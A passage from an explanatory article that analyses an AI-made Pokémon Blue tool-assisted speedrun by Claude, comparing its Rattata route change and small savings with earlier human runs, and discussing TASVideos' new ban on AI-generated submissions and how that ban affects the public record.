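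To get there, the runner has to take damage early. In TiKevin83's run, Squirtle lets a wild level-5 Pikachu knock it down to 1 HP. This Pikachu was one of the two encounters the bot found. まみむめRTA reports that Claude replaced an early Pikachu battle with a Rattata battle, a strategy people had already worked out in theory.

Gifvex proposed the theory in the TASVideos discussion of MrWint's run. The idea was to use a level-5 Rattata for red bar and turn off the battle animations slightly later. Gifvex had tried it as far as Brock's Onix and thought it saved a second. MrWint agreed that it would save one or two seconds but left it out because Squirtle's DVs, the hidden values that affect how strong a Pokémon becomes, weren't good enough for the new route. The player receives Squirtle near the beginning, so getting one with better DVs would have meant redoing the whole run.

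That is a lot of work to save a second or two. TiKevin83's run, which is about as long, took 174,326 rerecords (returns to an earlier point in the emulator). The judge accepted MrWint's run without the change, and TASVideos' rules don't penalize a submission for improvements found afterward. Five and a half years later, apparently nobody had made the change.

The Rattata battle, like klmz's flagpole glitch, is therefore a case of making a known idea work. Claude had to rebuild an 88-minute run around the new battle without losing the saved time elsewhere, but it didn't need to invent anything. An agent has an advantage at a job like this, where the idea is sound but people find the work too great for the reward.

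If MrWint's estimate is right, the Rattata accounts for one or two of the four seconds. The other two or three seconds, roughly 125 to 185 frames, came from many small optimisations throughout the game, which the article doesn't list. The run contains several dozen battles, so saving two or three frames in each would account for the difference. Better luck manipulation is the most likely explanation. At least one small saving was already public, because TASVideos users had pointed out that stopping short of the end of a corridor on the S.S. Anne, a ship in the game, saves two frames.

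A small time saving can still come from a new technique. Around the time TASVideos published TiKevin83's 2020 run, players noticed that the game can't play a jingle while the music is changing between two areas. Swapping two Pokémon at that moment, on the way into Cerulean City, skips the jingle and saves 30 frames. Players looked for other places to use the trick in *Blue* and *Yellow* and found none. Claude's run could include a similar trick, and we couldn't tell from the finishing time.

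| Change | Saving | Kind of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| TiKevin83: better luck and fewer turns in battles | about 15 s | Local optimisation |
| TiKevin83: Pidgey caught early | about 3 s | New route, on a small scale |
| Swapping Pokémon while the music changes | 30 frames | New technique |
| MrWint: Squirtle, then Tauros, in place of Nidoking | most of 67 s | New route |
| Claude: Rattata in place of Pikachu | 1–2 s | Making a known idea work |
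| Claude: small savings throughout | 2–3 s | Probably local optimisation |

MrWint's two route changes saved about 16 times as much time as Claude did. Claude had less time left to save, so this ratio doesn't measure their relative skill. The kind of change still matters for the question of new strategies. From the description, Claude seems to have kept MrWint's route except for one battle. By the definition in "What counts as a new strategy", swapping that battle gives the run a strategy that no earlier finished run had, though a person had already described it.

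### What is still unknown

まみむめRTA doesn't say which version of Claude made the run, how long it took or what it cost. The article also leaves out which tools Claude had, how much guidance it received, and whether it started from MrWint's input file.

The tools matter because Claude probably didn't choose more than 300,000 frames of input one by one. It may well have written a search program, or used one that *Pokémon* players had already made. If an existing bot with the same starting point and computing time also found the two or three seconds of small savings, Claude's main contribution would be setting up the search and getting the Rattata route to work.

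The source of the Rattata idea is easier to guess. Gifvex's suggestion and MrWint's reply are in the discussion of the run Claude had to beat. If Claude could use the internet, it probably found the idea there. If not, it may have read the discussion in training. It could also have worked the idea out for itself, but that is the least likely explanation because the suggestion was already public.

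Latiel or Latiel's friend (the article doesn't explain who is who) may have had no speedrunning experience, but Claude didn't necessarily work alone. Someone who knows nothing about speedrunning can still paste in forum posts, reject a bad result, or tell the model to keep going. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a program that finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of choices. Its headline discloses that Claude Opus 5 coached the program through dead ends, so readers know not to give Jev all the credit. The December article doesn't disclose what help, if any, Claude had.

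Anyone checking the time also has to count processor cycles instead of frames, because the emulator can count frames that are shorter than usual while the Game Boy's screen is off. TiKevin83's file has 321,698 frames, which would take 1:29:46 at the normal frame rate, but TASVideos timed it by processor cycles at 1:29:35.61. That ten-second difference is more than twice Claude's gain. If Latiel divided the number of frames by the normal rate, Claude's run is probably faster than reported.

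Assuming the time is correct, Claude improved a run that experts had refined for years. That is a far better result than any in SpeedrunBench's *Pokémon* task, where models cut less than 1% from a slow run full of mistakes. The model may have been stronger, but the working conditions probably mattered too. The benchmark's agents got only 200 verdicts, while someone using Claude at home can let it test as much as they can afford.

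### TASVideos' ban

まみむめRTA expects TASVideos to refuse the run, because the site has introduced a rule against AI-generated inputs and AI-assisted testing. The rule seems to be recent. The site rules included nothing about AI when an administrator last edited them in December 2025, and the news forum had no announcement of a ban by July 2026.

The article gives two reasons for the ban, the first of which is workload. Low-quality AI-made runs flooded the site, and some of the staff who had to check them resigned. TASVideos was already busy, with fifty runs published in May 2025 alone (ikuyo, 2026, *Load State*). A judge has to replay each submission, compare it with known records, and decide whether someone could easily improve it.

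Software projects have had the same problem. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) gives two reasons why five teams working on the Rust programming language adopted rules for AI-written contributions. Polished work no longer shows that its author put in effort or understood it, and easier writing makes the shortage of reviewers worse. A speedrun judge has one advantage over a code reviewer, since replaying the file shows how fast the run is. But if nobody has tried to optimise the game before, the judge still can't tell from the replay whether the run is good.

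The second reason is that TASVideos staff regard a tool-assisted run as a creative work as well as a race, and value the process of a person coming to understand a game. They compare their rule to limits on AI submissions in photography contests and mathematics journals. Some fans share this concern. *AI - The Death of Human Discovery In Speedrunning?*, a personal essay, describes a machine-learning program for the racing game *Trackmania* that took hours to find shortcuts that had taken players up to 20 years. Its author fears losing the pleasure of watching people make these discoveries.

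Opponents of the ban reply that tool-assisted speedrunning has always meant using every available tool to push a game to its limit. This record's history supports them, since a bot found two of the wild encounters in TiKevin83's 2020 run. TASVideos users also elected eien86, who wrote the search program Jaffar, as TASer of 2025. In 2026, the site approved several new tools, each made for a single game, and one of its administrators wrote that the site had to keep up as authors found new ways of making runs.

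This is a good answer to anyone who thinks automation has no place in the hobby, but it does little to address the complaint about workload, because the number of bad submissions doesn't depend on what tool-assisted speedrunning is supposed to mean. It also only partly addresses the point about understanding. TiKevin83 used a bot and then explained the run battle by battle so other players could learn from it, which a person who only typed a request to Claude may not be able to do.

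A narrower rule could deal with most of the workload. The preprint server arXiv, for instance, bans authors for a year if they clearly haven't checked what a language model wrote, 404 Media reported. TASVideos could accept AI-made runs only if they beat a published record, and have a program replay each file before a person looks at it. That would let Claude's run through and keep out most of the junk. Judges would still have to check that a run follows the glitchless rules, because a program searching for ways to save frames could easily break them by accident.

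### How the ban affects the evidence

TASVideos is the main public archive of tool-assisted runs, and its dated files and notes make it possible to trace the Rattata idea to gifvex. If the site refuses AI-made runs, its judges won't check Claude's file, and future researchers won't find the run beside the human ones. Latiel can publish the file and the logs elsewhere, and anyone with an emulator could replay the run, but experts would have less reason to work out where the small savings came from.

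The ban also gives people a reason to hide what AI did. まみむめRTA reports that several people in the Reddit discussion pointed out that players can't ignore a faster route once they know about it. Someone could rebuild Claude's run by hand and submit it, and it would be very hard to prove that the improvements came from AI. TASVideos doesn't require credit for copied time-saving strategies, so the submitter might not have to lie, depending on how the site applies its rule to ideas rather than inputs.

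The archive would then be missing runs by people who disclosed their use of AI, while AI discoveries that people passed off as their own would count as human. A survey of published runs would therefore undercount AI discoveries and overstate human ones. A later benchmark that measured agents against the human record could be comparing one AI with another.

A more immediate problem is that TASVideos already requires a new run to match or beat all known records, including those on YouTube. If Claude's run counts, the next person to submit a glitchless *Pokémon Blue* run would have to match or beat a time that the site won't publish. If it doesn't count, TASVideos could publish a human run of 1:28:27 as the new record, even though Claude's run is publicly viewable and more than two seconds faster.
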